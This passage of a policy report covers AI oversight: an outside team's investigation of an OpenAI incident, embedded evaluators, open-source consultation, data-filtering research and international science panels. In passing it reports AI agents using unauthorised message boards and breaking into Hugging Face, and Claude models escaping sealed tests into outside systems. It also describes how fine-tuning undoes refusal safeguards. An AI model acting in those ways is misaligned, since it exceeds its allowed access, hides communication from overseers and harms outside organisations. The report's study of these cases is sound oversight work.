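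The extra days gave the team many more transcripts. At first it had about 285, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. By the last visit it had about 1,300, most of them from a simpler search for agents that had used the main message board. To check whether this set was complete, the team picked 100 messages at random and tried to trace each one to a transcript. It concluded that the agents in its set were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant messages. A regulator can check a company's documents the same way, by sampling events from one set of records and looking for them in another.

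Most of the transcripts were too long for three people to read, so the team gave much of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the incident. These agents made errors that the team did not notice for some time.

The two reports were published on the same day but provide only limited confirmation of each other. OpenAI drew partly on the outside team's findings, while the team did not see OpenAI's report in advance and had no mandate to check it or to assess the safeguards, the full extent of the breach or OpenAI's planned repairs. The team's evidence came almost entirely from 7 to 13 July, although OpenAI has said that agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May and that the compromise of its own systems continued after 13 July. On those matters, readers still depend largely on OpenAI and the advisers it chose. According to The Decoder,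 METR has argued that a thorough investigation would also require the ability to reproduce the behaviour and search the training data for similar cases.

### How a check can fail

Time is often the easiest limit to see. If the outside team had left OpenAI after the planned two days, it would have based its report on a much smaller set of transcripts that the company had selected.

Contracts can also limit what the public learns. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post. METR had accepted the same terms for an earlier model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR understood informally that OpenAI was checking only for confidential information, and said it changed no conclusions because of the review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information, and METR warned readers not to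 treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

Even when a company cannot veto a report, the evaluator may soften it to keep access. Wijk and colleagues were unusually open about this pressure. They knew their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after a serious incident, and this affected their judgement calls during drafting and redaction, though they stood by their substantive conclusions. Readers cannot tell what they would have written otherwise, which is a good reason to give a public body its own right to investigate.

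Evaluators also face a conflict of interest when the companies they check pay them. METR took no fee from OpenAI for the investigation, though it used about $400,000 of free credits for OpenAI's models. It can afford to refuse fees because, according to METR, it raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026. Smaller evaluators may not have that choice. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays Accenture, the consulting firm it has chosen as an evaluator, and that the two already run a joint business group.

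A test can also cause the kind of harm it is supposed to detect. Anthropic disclosed in 2026 that its Claude models had reached the internet from cybersecurity tests that were meant to be sealed off, and had then entered the systems of outside organisations. METR is investigating those cases. Hiring outside testers does not remove this risk. The testing firm Irregular also meant to isolate OpenAI models from the internet, but the models reached it. AISI, which had given OpenAI models internet access on purpose, also had to report an incident.

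Before a body commissions a dangerous test, it should ask who has checked the connections, who will watch the agents and who can stop them. If something goes wrong, an outside reviewer also needs to examine the evaluator's conduct.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to let independent evaluators work inside their companies with access similar to an employee's. Less than a week later, more than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). Under its conditions, evaluators must keep full editorial control and publish the terms of their access. They must not have other significant business with frontier developers or accept pay that depends on their findings. Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture seems not to meet the condition on other business.

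Anthropic has gone further and begun giving a team from the outside evaluator METR employee-like access, as it announced on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR employees received company hardware, office space and access to internal systems, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They could not access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public.

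In the first result, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative in reaching them. Anthropic said the information could help other developers move faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know where the gaps are. But METR said much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and readers cannot judge whether METR chose the right ones.

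OpenAI named its evaluators a month later in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table combines details from Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

| Evaluator at OpenAI | Subject | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers' intentions, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; may publicly explain the limits of its work |
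| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks from early December; no fee; OpenAI approves the staff |
| METR | Alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Two separate assessments |
| Goodfire | Analysis of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |

These pilots give evaluators much more than the final version of a model, but they probably fall short of OpenAI's pledge. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objected that no evaluator can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seem free to talk to employees. Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation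 with any employee who is not on an approved list. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of evaluators but agreed that the programme does not meet the pledge.

Employees may also be reluctant to talk, so evaluators should not assume that staff have no concerns just because they raise none. According to a CNBC report reposted in Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), OpenAI dismissed three people in the weeks before it announced the programme, and two of them believe they were dismissed because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this and says that they broke its rules on sensitive information.

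Transluce may test at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but its publication terms bar it from publishing results about such models. The main model in the Hugging Face incident was internal, so Transluce could find similar behaviour in another internal model and be unable to tell the public. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted findings. A regulator or safety institute should ask for them too.

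## Getting input from open-source communities

The EU AI Office could question OpenAI and Anthropic because each company has an address and staff whose job is to reply. The open-source community has no head office, so a public body that wants to use its knowledge has to choose the right people and organisations for each question.

### Whom to invite

| Type | Example | What to ask about | What it probably cannot answer |
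|---|---|---|---|
| Research group | EleutherAI, which volunteers started in 2020 and which later became a non-profit institute | How training data and methods affect a model's behaviour | How businesses use the model |
| Foundation | The PyTorch Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation | Licences, trademarks and how projects make decisions | Technical details that its staff leave to maintainers |
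| Hosting platform | Hugging Face | Which models people publish, copy and complain about | What people do with a model after downloading it |
| Maintainers of widely used software | The people who approve changes to llama.cpp or vLLM, two programs for running models | Whether a proposed safeguard would work in practice | Whether it would satisfy the law |
| Company that releases open weights | Meta, Mistral or Alibaba | How it trained and tested the original model | How modified copies behave |

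The types overlap. Nvidia, for example, sells the chips that run many AI models, publishes its own models and helps fund open-source foundations. It has also agreed to buy Hugging Face.

Maintainers are the easiest to overlook because few have policy staff or attend policy meetings. But they can often spot an unworkable rule quickly. If a government plans to require watermarks on AI-generated images, a maintainer can point out that anyone who runs the software at home can delete the line of code that adds the watermark.

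Officials can find maintainers to consult without having a foundation nominate them. Public code repositories record who wrote and approved each change, so an official can look up the software that a rule would affect and invite the people who did most of the work on it in the past year. It also helps to ask each person invited to name others who disagree with them. A good list would include people outside the United States and Europe, since Chinese companies publish some of the most popular open-weight models.

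### Why the definition matters

The Open Source Initiative (OSI), a non-profit that has maintained the standard definition of open-source software since 1998, published a separate definition for AI in October 2024. It requires that anyone be free to use the system for any purpose, study it, modify it and share it without asking permission. The developer must release the weights and the complete code for training and running the system, and give enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

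The definition does not require developers to publish their training data. Critics such as the Software Freedom Conservancy object that nobody can fully study or rebuild a system without that data. The OSI replies that privacy and copyright law often prevent developers from sharing data, such as medical records. Even so, the definition excludes many models that companies advertise as open source. When the OSI tested the definition on existing models, EleutherAI's Pythia met it, but Meta's Llama 2 and Mistral's Mixtral did not.

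The EU AI Act exempts a general-purpose model as open source only if its licence lets people access, use, modify and distribute it, and the provider publishes the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. A company that releases weights under a standard open-source licence but keeps its training code secret can therefore qualify for the EU exemption, though not for the OSI's label. A company that bars commercial use qualifies for neither.

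Companies have a strong reason to argue over the definition of "open source" because an exemption can save them a lot of paperwork. Under a loose definition, a company can qualify while giving outsiders little to study. But if a law required developers to publish all their training data, very few would qualify, and some non-profits would lose the exemption because they cannot legally publish theirs. A body that writes an exemption should list the components developers must publish to qualify, instead of relying on the words "open source".

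### Shared test software

The open-source community also supplies tools that others use to test models. EleutherAI's Language Model Evaluation Harness is one of the most popular. It runs many tests on many models through the same program, which makes results easier to compare and repeat.

To add a test, an outsider copies the public code and writes a short configuration file. The file specifies where to find the questions, how to present them to a model and how to score the answers. The outsider then runs the test, usually compares the results with published ones and asks the maintainers to include the test. The maintainers review the file in public and may ask for changes. Once they accept it, anyone can run the test by typing its name.

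Companies including Nvidia and Cohere have used the harness internally, and Hugging Face used it for a public ranking of open models. In 2023, users of the ranking noticed that Meta's LLaMA 65B scored much lower on MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, than Meta had reported. Hugging Face's staff investigated and reported in a blog post, *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?*, that the model scored about 49% with the harness and about 64% with the test's original code. The original code compared the probabilities the model gave to the letters A to D, while the harness compared the probabilities of the full answers. EleutherAI then updated the harness.

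Outsiders could find the cause because all the code was public. But the episode shows that a default setting, like METR's scoring rule for GPT-5.6 Sol, can determine which side of a legal threshold a model falls on. A rule that relies on a shared test should therefore specify the software version and settings as well as the test.

AISI released its testing software, Inspect, under an open-source licence in 2024. Outsiders can contribute tests to a companion collection, and other evaluators, including METR, have adopted the software. A government without a large testing team can use Inspect to start testing cheaply, though its staff still need to understand what each test measures.

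### Safety research on open models

Companies' usual safeguards work poorly on models that anyone can modify. A developer can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, but a user with the weights can often undo that training with little effort. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) instead tested removing dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learned it. The team came from EleutherAI, AISI and the University of Oxford, so the study is a good example of what a public body can gain by working with an open-source group.

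The researchers listed keywords related to dangerous biology. About 92% of the documents in the main training set contained fewer than two of these words and passed without further checks. For one model, the team removed the rest. For another, it used a small language model during the final phase of training to find harmless biology texts among the flagged documents and put them back. Even the more elaborate filter used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

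The team then trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on filtered or unfiltered data. It measured what the models had learned with a multiple-choice test of biology knowledge that is related to biological weapons but fairly harmless in itself. The original test was flawed, because always choosing the longest answer scored 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing.

The researchers therefore removed questions that other models could answer without seeing the question. They also made a version in which the model judged each answer without seeing the alternatives.

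On that harder version, the filtered models did about as well as random guessing. The team observed no loss of unrelated abilities. It then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the models on 305 million tokens (words or parts of words) of relevant scientific text. The filtered models substantially resisted this for up to 10,000 training steps, more than ten times as long as the existing safeguards that developers add after training. Fine-tuning on unrelated text quickly undid one of those safeguards but left the filtered models unchanged.

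The study has several important limits:

- The filtered models could still use dangerous information that someone put in front of them, for example through a search tool. Another safeguard, which disrupts a model's internal processing of dangerous topics, helped with this, but no combination withstood fine-tuning and supplied documents together.
- The models were small and less capable than other open models of their size, and the test measured factual knowledge, not the ability to make a weapon.
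- Filtering seems to work better for precise knowledge than for general tendencies, such as producing abusive text.

Ten thousand steps is also a modest obstacle in absolute terms. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that undoing the filter from *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100 in computing time, if the attacker already had suitable data. That condition matters a great deal because the dataset and test that O'Brien and colleagues used cost more than $200,000 to create, and they expect truly dangerous data to be harder to obtain.

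In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual words and phrases from training data instead of whole documents, using medical knowledge as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge. The filter worked better as models grew. Their largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, did only as well on medical text as an unfiltered model trained with about 7,000 times less computing power. When they filtered whole documents instead, the factor was only about 30.

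Maiwald and colleagues, several of whom work at AISI, tested models that predict the properties of proteins. Removing viral proteins from the training data lowered performance on those proteins, but fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored it for about $80 or less, even in their largest model. Attackers can easily find viral protein sequences in public databases, so they would not face the shortage of data that may protect a filtered language model. Regulators should therefore be careful about applying results from one kind of model to another.

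Developers have to filter training data before training begins, so a regulator that first asks about filtering shortly before release is probably too late. Regulators should ask early what a developer plans to remove, how it will find that material and how it will test the result. O'Brien and colleagues found that several frontier developers had mentioned filtering, but none had given precise details on these points.

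Open research can be useful even when some material is withheld. The team released its code and models so that others could check and extend the work, but as a precaution it withheld the documents it had filtered out.

### From a joint paper to the EU exemptions

Open-source organisations can also supply legislative text and argue for changes to it. In July 2023, Creative Commons, EleutherAI, GitHub, Hugging Face, LAION and Open Future published a joint paper, *Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act*, while the EU was negotiating the law. The final Act included part of what they wanted.

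| What the organisations wanted | What the final Act provides |
|---|---|
| Developers should not face the Act's duties just because they work together on open-source components or publish them in a repository | An exemption for AI systems under free and open-source licences, with exceptions for high-risk systems, prohibited practices and systems with transparency duties |
| Requirements for foundation models (large general-purpose models) should take account of open-source development | Fewer duties for open general-purpose models, unless they pose systemic risk |
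| Researchers should be able to do limited testing in real-world conditions under the research exemption | The research exemption excludes such testing, though separate rules allow some of it |

The paper may have helped to protect the exemption for open-source components, but similar wording in the final Act doesn't prove it. The European Parliament had already adopted an exemption in June 2023, a month before the paper appeared, and the organisations partly wanted to keep and clarify that wording. In November, France, Germany and Italy also opposed strict rules for foundation models, partly in the interests of their own companies.

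The exemptions are also only partial. A volunteer group that publishes a small general-purpose model meeting the EU's conditions doesn't have to prepare technical documentation for the AI Office or for companies that build on the model. If the group is outside the EU, it doesn't have to appoint a representative there. But it still needs a policy for complying with copyright law and must publish a summary of its training data.

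The group would lose these exemptions if the model posed systemic risk. The Act presumes such a risk when training uses more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations, far beyond the budget of most volunteers. The exemptions also do not normally apply if the developer makes money from the model, for example by charging for it or for support. Publishing it in an open repository does not by itself count as making money. A company that builds the model into a high-risk product, such as software for sorting job applications, has to follow the rules for high-risk systems.

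### When a modified model causes harm

Incident reporting is much harder to organise for open models. Suppose a small company publishes an open-weight model, and people upload 400 modified versions of it to a hosting platform. A pseudonymous programmer trains one of them to summarise medical notes in Portuguese, and a software firm builds that version into a product for clinics. The product leaves a drug allergy out of a patient's summary, and the patient becomes seriously ill. The law requires "the provider" to report serious incidents within 15 days, but it may be unclear whether that means the company, the programmer or the software firm.

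| Party | What it knows | What it probably does not know |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic | What happened to the patient | Which model the product uses |
| Software firm | The exact version, its settings and possibly its logs | Whether other products have the same fault |
| Programmer | How he or she modified the model | That a clinic uses it |
| Hosting platform | Which public versions come from the same original | That anyone has been harmed, or who holds private copies |
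| Original developer | How it trained the original model | That most of the modified versions exist |

If "the provider" means the original developer, the duty to report falls on a company that may never learn about the incident. The programmer may be impossible to find. The software firm is the best choice because it has a contract with the clinic and can identify the version, but it can report only if the clinic tells it about the patient. The law therefore needs to require the clinic to notify the firm and the firm to notify the authority.

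The report should include a digital fingerprint of the model file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. Investigators can then obtain the right version and run the same medical notes through it and the original. If only the modified version leaves out the allergy, the programmer's further training of the model probably caused the fault. If the original also leaves it out, many of the other versions may be unsafe. The platform can warn the people who uploaded those versions, but nobody can reliably warn people who hold private copies.

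The EU's incident-reporting duty for general-purpose models would probably not help here, since it covers only models with systemic risk. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, someone who modifies a model generally becomes its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. The programmer would use far less than that. The rules for high-risk AI systems are a better fit, if they cover the clinic's product.

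The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which covers the security of software and connected devices, is a useful precedent. It created a separate category for organisations, such as foundations, that support open-source software meant for commercial use. These "stewards" must report vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting, to the extent that they help develop the software, but authorities cannot fine them. A similar duty for AI hosting platforms could require them to pass on warnings without making them responsible for every model they host.

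### The dispute over open weights

Supporters of open weights argue that outsiders can find more problems when they can examine a model. Open models also let universities, small companies and poorer countries use AI without permission from a large developer. The examples above support this argument. EleutherAI and AISI could study data filtering in detail because they had public training data and an open model design, and others could then build on their work.

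The main argument against publishing a model's weights is that nobody can recall them. If a closed model turns out to be dangerous, its developer can change it, block a user or switch it off. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a safer version, but people can keep using the old one.

Much of the disagreement over releasing open models is about what to compare them with. Supporters usually ask how much an open model adds to what people can already do with search engines, textbooks and closed models. If it adds little, restricting it does little for safety and may mainly protect large companies from competition. Critics worry more about future models, because a release that adds only a little danger today may set a precedent for one that adds much more. Both sides could accept the same test results and still disagree about how much risk is acceptable when a release cannot be undone.

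The gap between open and closed models gives governments time to prepare. In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues cited estimates that open-weight models were six to twelve months behind closed ones. The research group Epoch AI estimated an average gap of about three months in October 2025. A year later, Maiwald and colleagues made a general remark, not based on a new measurement, that open models might spread dangerous frontier capabilities "a few months after their release".

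A safety institute that tests closed models can give early warning about open ones. Suppose it finds in January that a closed model can guide a beginner through a dangerous laboratory procedure. If open models trail closed ones by three months, health and security agencies would have until about April to prepare before anyone could download a similar model, or until the following January if the gap is twelve months.

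Officials should treat these estimates as rough guides. The gap in an ability that matters, such as hacking, can be smaller or larger than the average across many benchmarks. Some open models may also do better on public benchmarks than in real work, which would make the gap look too small. Comparisons of public models miss the stronger models that developers often have but have not released. The gap also depends on a few companies continuing to publish their best weights, and any of them could stop.

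### Who speaks for the community

The open-source community has no elected representatives. A maintainer can describe the bugs in a particular program but cannot commit other developers to a policy. When a foundation or company claims to speak for the community, officials should ask who approved the statement, how many maintainers saw it and whether any objected.

Volunteers' lack of time also affects who takes part, because those who attend meetings are more likely to have flexible jobs or a sponsor. People who maintain important software in their spare time may not hear about a consultation before it closes.

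Companies also fund much of the work. Like the Frontier Model Forum, the Linux Foundation belongs to the US tax category for trade associations. When it set up the PyTorch Foundation in 2022, the governing board included representatives of Amazon, AMD, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Separate technical leaders guide the software, so the board doesn't decide every change to the code. But a foundation may hesitate to support a rule that its largest sponsors oppose. Volunteer groups can depend on companies too. The *Deep Ignorance* team used chips that the cloud company CoreWeave had donated to EleutherAI, though that doesn't make the team's results wrong.

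Companies sometimes advocate for openness themselves. In July 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, shared a letter asking the US government not to place undue limits on open-weight models. Mint's *What would Jensen Huang's Nvidia exit mean for open-source AI?* reports that 25 companies signed it, including Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Palantir and Hugging Face. The letter is good evidence of the signatories' views, but not of independent maintainers' views.

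Nvidia has a commercial interest in open models. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia debuts new AI models at GTC Washington* points out that the success of Nvidia's open models could keep its chips and software at the centre of the industry. Free models can benefit a chipmaker because people need hardware to run them. Nvidia's arguments may still be correct, but a public body should record them as coming from a chipmaker.

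### Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face

Nvidia's plan to buy Hugging Face makes these problems more urgent. Huang (2026) announced the roughly $12.93 billion agreement on 3 September in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*. According to Huang, the platform hosts more than 3 million models and 500,000 datasets and has more than 18 million users. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, had approached Huang about the company's future.

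Huang promised that Hugging Face would remain open to models from every developer, and that users would not need Nvidia's chips or cloud services. He also called Nvidia the platform's largest contributor of open models and data, with more than 500 models and 250 datasets, but did not explain how he measured this. By number alone, 500 models would be less than 0.02% of the platform's models, so even a very large contributor could not claim to represent its users.

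The promises don't rule out subtler forms of influence. The Indian Express' *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion* (2026) reports that some social media commenters worry Nvidia could make models on the platform run fastest on its own chips. Rival chipmakers use Hugging Face to test and distribute their work, and may be less willing to depend on it under Nvidia's ownership. But Nvidia has the money and engineers to make the platform more reliable, and supporters argue that the purchase could strengthen American open-source AI against Chinese competition.

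NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say* reports that US competition officials at the Department of Justice have also asked about the purchase. They wanted to know whether the purchase would give Nvidia control over a fundamental distribution point for AI, and how Nvidia might use the platform to harm rivals. These questions came alongside a broader inquiry into Nvidia that began under President Biden, and they may not lead to any action.

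The department has also examined Nvidia's December 2025 purchase of SchedMD, whose open-source software helps run supercomputers. Some AI specialists worried about losing access to the software, and Nvidia promised to keep it open. A regulator could check how well Nvidia has kept that promise before relying on a similar one about Hugging Face.

Nvidia had not completed the purchase by late November 2026 and expected to do so in the first half of 2027. Huang resigned as chief executive in November after reports about his private life, and his resignation raised doubts about Nvidia's support for open models. The board reinstated him on 23 November, according to *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote* (Orton, 2026). His return probably makes a sudden change of plan less likely, but a platform that governments and researchers depend on should not need one executive's support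 to stay open.

Even before the purchase is complete, Hugging Face staff should declare the planned sale when they advise public bodies on AI policy, because the company already has a financial tie to Nvidia. Once Nvidia owns Hugging Face, a consultation should not count submissions from the two companies as independent of each other. Public bodies should also consider ownership when they use older evidence, such as the 2023 joint paper. Microsoft owns GitHub, which signed the paper, so after the purchase two of the six signatories would belong to large AI companies.

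Public bodies should also reduce their technical dependence on Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents broke into in July 2026. The platform hosts the *Deep Ignorance* models and much of their training data, and many tests in EleutherAI's harness download their questions from it. A safety institute that relies on this material should keep its own copies, where the licences allow, and check that its tests still run if the platform is unavailable.

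### Making it easier to take part

A public body can make participation easier by putting its draft in a public repository, where people can comment on particular sentences and see every later change. Volunteers in any time zone can then reply in the evening. The body should also accept comments by email, because some useful contributors do not use code repositories, and because GitHub, the best-known host for them, belongs to Microsoft.

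Narrow questions usually get better answers than requests for general views. A maintainer can much more easily answer "Could your software record which version of a model produced an answer, and how could a user switch that off?" than "What do you think of our reporting rules?", which favours organisations with policy departments. The body asking for input should publish its reasons for accepting or rejecting the main suggestions, so that volunteers can see whether their time made a difference.

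The body should pay maintainers for work that takes more than an hour or two. Paying 20 maintainers €500 a day for ten days each would cost €100,000. Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency already uses public money to support maintainers of important open-source software. A public body could fund advice on AI rules in a similar way, without placing conditions on the conclusions.

Contributors should declare their employer, sponsors and any large grants. Someone who fears harassment could give this information privately and publish comments under a pseudonym. The body collecting the comments could then report how many came from volunteers, foundations and companies, grouping firms that have the same owner. If almost all the comments come from companies, the body should contact more maintainers before it describes the result as the community's view.

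## Getting a scientific assessment from academic networks

An open-source maintainer can tell a government whether a safeguard would work in a particular program, but assessing the research as a whole on a risk requires people to read hundreds of studies, decide which to trust and summarise them. International bodies mostly turn to academics for this, and they have two working models to copy. For the International AI Safety Report, a chair and a team of writers control the text, while governments and companies comment on drafts. On the UN panel, the 40 members are jointly responsible for what they publish.

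### The International AI Safety Report

The original rules, in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), let the chair appoint the writers and make the final decision on scope and wording. They covered only the first report, published in interim form in May 2024 and in full in January 2025, but the second edition worked in much the same way. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) state in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that the writing team had full discretion over the content and that Bengio, as chair, had ultimate responsibility for it.

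The second edition took about a year. Planning ran from February to July 2025. After consulting widely, the team narrowed the scope to risks from the most capable systems and dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, partly to avoid duplicating the UN panel's work. More than 30 people wrote the text. Most came from universities, research institutes and non-profits, and none listed a frontier developer as an employer. Outside specialists commented on early drafts. Three larger groups then reviewed a combined draft: senior scientific advisers, an Expert Advisory Panel, and representatives of industry and civil society.

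Governments take part through the Expert Advisory Panel. The 2026 edition lists nominees from 29 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN. China is on the list, but the United States is not. Australia's nominee was Liming Zhu, a research director at its national science agency, according to the Australian Department of Industry's *International AI safety report 2026* (2025). Nominees give only technical feedback, such as pointing out an error or a missing study, and cannot remove a finding that embarrasses their government. Under the 2024 rules, if the nominees cannot agree, the chair decides, and anyone who still objects can have the objection noted in a footnote or appendix.

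Companies have a similar role. Eighteen of them reviewed the 2026 draft, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, but no Chinese developer. About 30 organisations reviewed it as civil society, although one, NASSCOM, is the trade association of India's software industry. The writers accepted comments "where appropriate". The published report names the reviewers but does not include their comments, so readers cannot tell whether a company persuaded the writers to soften a sentence about its own models. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) publishes reviewers' comments with the authors' replies, and the Safety Report could do the same with little effort.

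The project also depends heavily on the British government. AISI supplied nine of the 14 people in the secretariat, and the Crown owns the copyright. Britain has no formal power over the findings, but it could make the next edition difficult to produce by withdrawing its staff.

### The UN panel

In 2025, governments negotiated over how much control to keep over the new panel. An early UN draft, quoted in comments by the International Chamber of Commerce (ICC, 2025), provided for an Advisory Committee alongside the experts. *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025), by Julia Morse, Robert Trager and Ranjit Lall, suggested a council of 40 member states, a committee of 15 to 20 experts and four working groups. Oweke represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI. In *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Oweke recalls that developing countries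 wanted governments to have some say in how the panel was run, while richer countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence. The final text, General Assembly resolution 79/325 of August 2025, has no committee of states.

The UN General Assembly asked the Secretary-General to hold an open call and recommend 40 people, balanced by region and gender. No more than two could share a nationality or an employer, and UN staff could not apply. There were more than 2,600 candidates, according to Guterres's *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*. The International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO and the UN's digital office reviewed the candidates.

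The Assembly appointed all 40 panel members in February 2026, for terms that end on 11 February 2029. The United States insisted on a recorded vote and called the panel "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* records a vote of 117 to 2, with Paraguay joining the United States in opposition and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. The Assembly voted on the whole list, so countries could not reject individual candidates. Ukraine supported the panel but abstained because of the Russian member's reported links to state institutions.

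At the same meeting, Britain urged the new members to agree on rules for writing reports, using evidence and handling disagreements, and to publish them. The resolution had left all of this open. At the IPCC and its counterpart for biodiversity, IPBES, an assembly of governments sets such rules. Oweke notes that on the AI panel, this is the responsibility of the co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs. The co-chairs are Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize.

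The panel first met in March and had about three months to write. It met once in person, for three days, and more than 60 times online. Three people from the United Nations University helped with drafting and took instructions on content from the panel, not from UN officials. The panel treated the result as a basis for wider consultation with outside experts, so much of the outside scrutiny will come after publication. The Safety Report's reviewers, by contrast, saw a draft.

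Minkara wrote on a UN web page that the panel would publish its first annual report in July 2026. The panel instead released a preliminary report on 1 July, and its first comprehensive report is due in 2027 (United Nations, 2026).

| Step | International AI Safety Report | UN panel |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the authors | The chair appoints them | The Secretary-General recommends 40 people after an open call; the General Assembly appoints them |
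| Writing | More than 30 writers, in about a year | 40 members with drafting support, in about three months for the preliminary report |
| Governments' role | Their nominees comment on a draft | They vote on the members and hear updates up to twice a year |
| Companies' role | They comment on a draft | No formal role as reviewers, though some members work for companies |
| Final decision on the text | The chair | The panel |
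| Disagreement among contributors | A footnote or appendix, under the 2024 rules | A general disclaimer |

### Should governments approve the text?

Neither model gives governments the power they have at the IPCC, where they approve the summary for policymakers line by line. Delegates and scientists go through the draft together, and a sentence is accepted only when nobody objects to it. The scientists can refuse a change that contradicts the full report, but delegates can insist on leaving something out.

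The best argument for this procedure is that a government cannot easily dispute findings it has already accepted. Its officials also learn the science in detail, because they have to argue about it. When governments later negotiate a treaty, they start from the same text.

But approval takes time and can remove useful information. In 2014, governments deleted figures from the summary of the IPCC's report on cutting emissions because the figures grouped countries by income and showed how much each group emitted. The figures remained only in the much longer full report. According to Oweke, an IPCC cycle takes six to seven years and an IPBES cycle takes three, and IPCC approval has become harder as climate change has become more politicised.

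Line-by-line approval would probably work even less well for AI. The UN panel counted 107 notable AI models in 2025, 94 of them produced by American and Chinese institutions. If every government had to agree, the American and Chinese governments, which have the largest commercial interest, could each block a sentence about their own companies, and one of them voted against appointing the panel. It is therefore better for experts to control the findings, even though this makes the report easier for a government to ignore.

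No government can edit the panel's text, but the experts who write it still face political pressure. The General Assembly may decide in its 2027–28 session whether the panel continues in its present form, soon after the first comprehensive report is due. Panel members who want it to survive therefore have a reason to avoid offending governments. They have a similar reason to avoid offending contributors, because the panel relies on voluntary funding.

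Governments can still help choose the questions, as they do at the IPCC and IPBES. The UN panel has said it is ready to take on new tasks from member states. China has asked it to make capacity-building a core issue, and a group of African governments could ask which safety tests work in their languages. Through requests like these, governments can influence what the experts study without dictating the conclusions. But governments might ask only convenient questions, so the panel should also be free to choose some topics itself.

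### One text or recorded disagreement?

The UN panel's preliminary report represents "a broad consensus", and "no member is expected to endorse every single point". Tucker and colleagues quote this as "no member endorses every point", which is a stronger statement. The original wording allows each member to disagree with something without implying that every member does.

Their main objection is still sound. The panel's mandate includes documenting disagreement, and the disclaimer does not show which findings members disputed or how many disputed them. Suppose 39 members accept that AI's scores on difficult tests have risen quickly, but only 24 accept that companies may soon lose control of their AI agents. If the report states both claims with equal confidence, a minister cannot tell that the second is much more contested.

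A single text has advantages too. Forty sets of objections would make a report hard to read, and a company or government could quote a lone dissenter as proof that the science is unsettled. Some members might face trouble in their home countries if their individual positions became public. A general disclaimer may also make the report bolder, since members can accept it without defending every line. Three months was probably too short for the panel to agree on how confident it was in each claim.

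The Safety Report has a similar disclaimer, but the 2024 rules also tell its writers to explain where and why experts disagree. The 2026 edition does this for jobs, reporting that some economists expect new jobs to make up for those that AI eliminates, while others think automation could significantly reduce employment and wages. The passage describes a dispute among economists in general and does not show whether any of the writers or government nominees objected to it.

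The IPCC labels its main findings with a level of confidence, based on the amount of evidence and how well it agrees. It also gives some words a fixed meaning, so that "likely" means a probability of at least 66%. Tucker and colleagues want the UN panel to use similar language and to present competing scientific views where there is no consensus. The panel could start with its 10 or 20 most important findings, publish the number of members who accept each one without naming them, and let anyone add a short signed dissent. This would show readers where the disputes are without filling the text with footnotes.

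### How quickly a finding goes out of date

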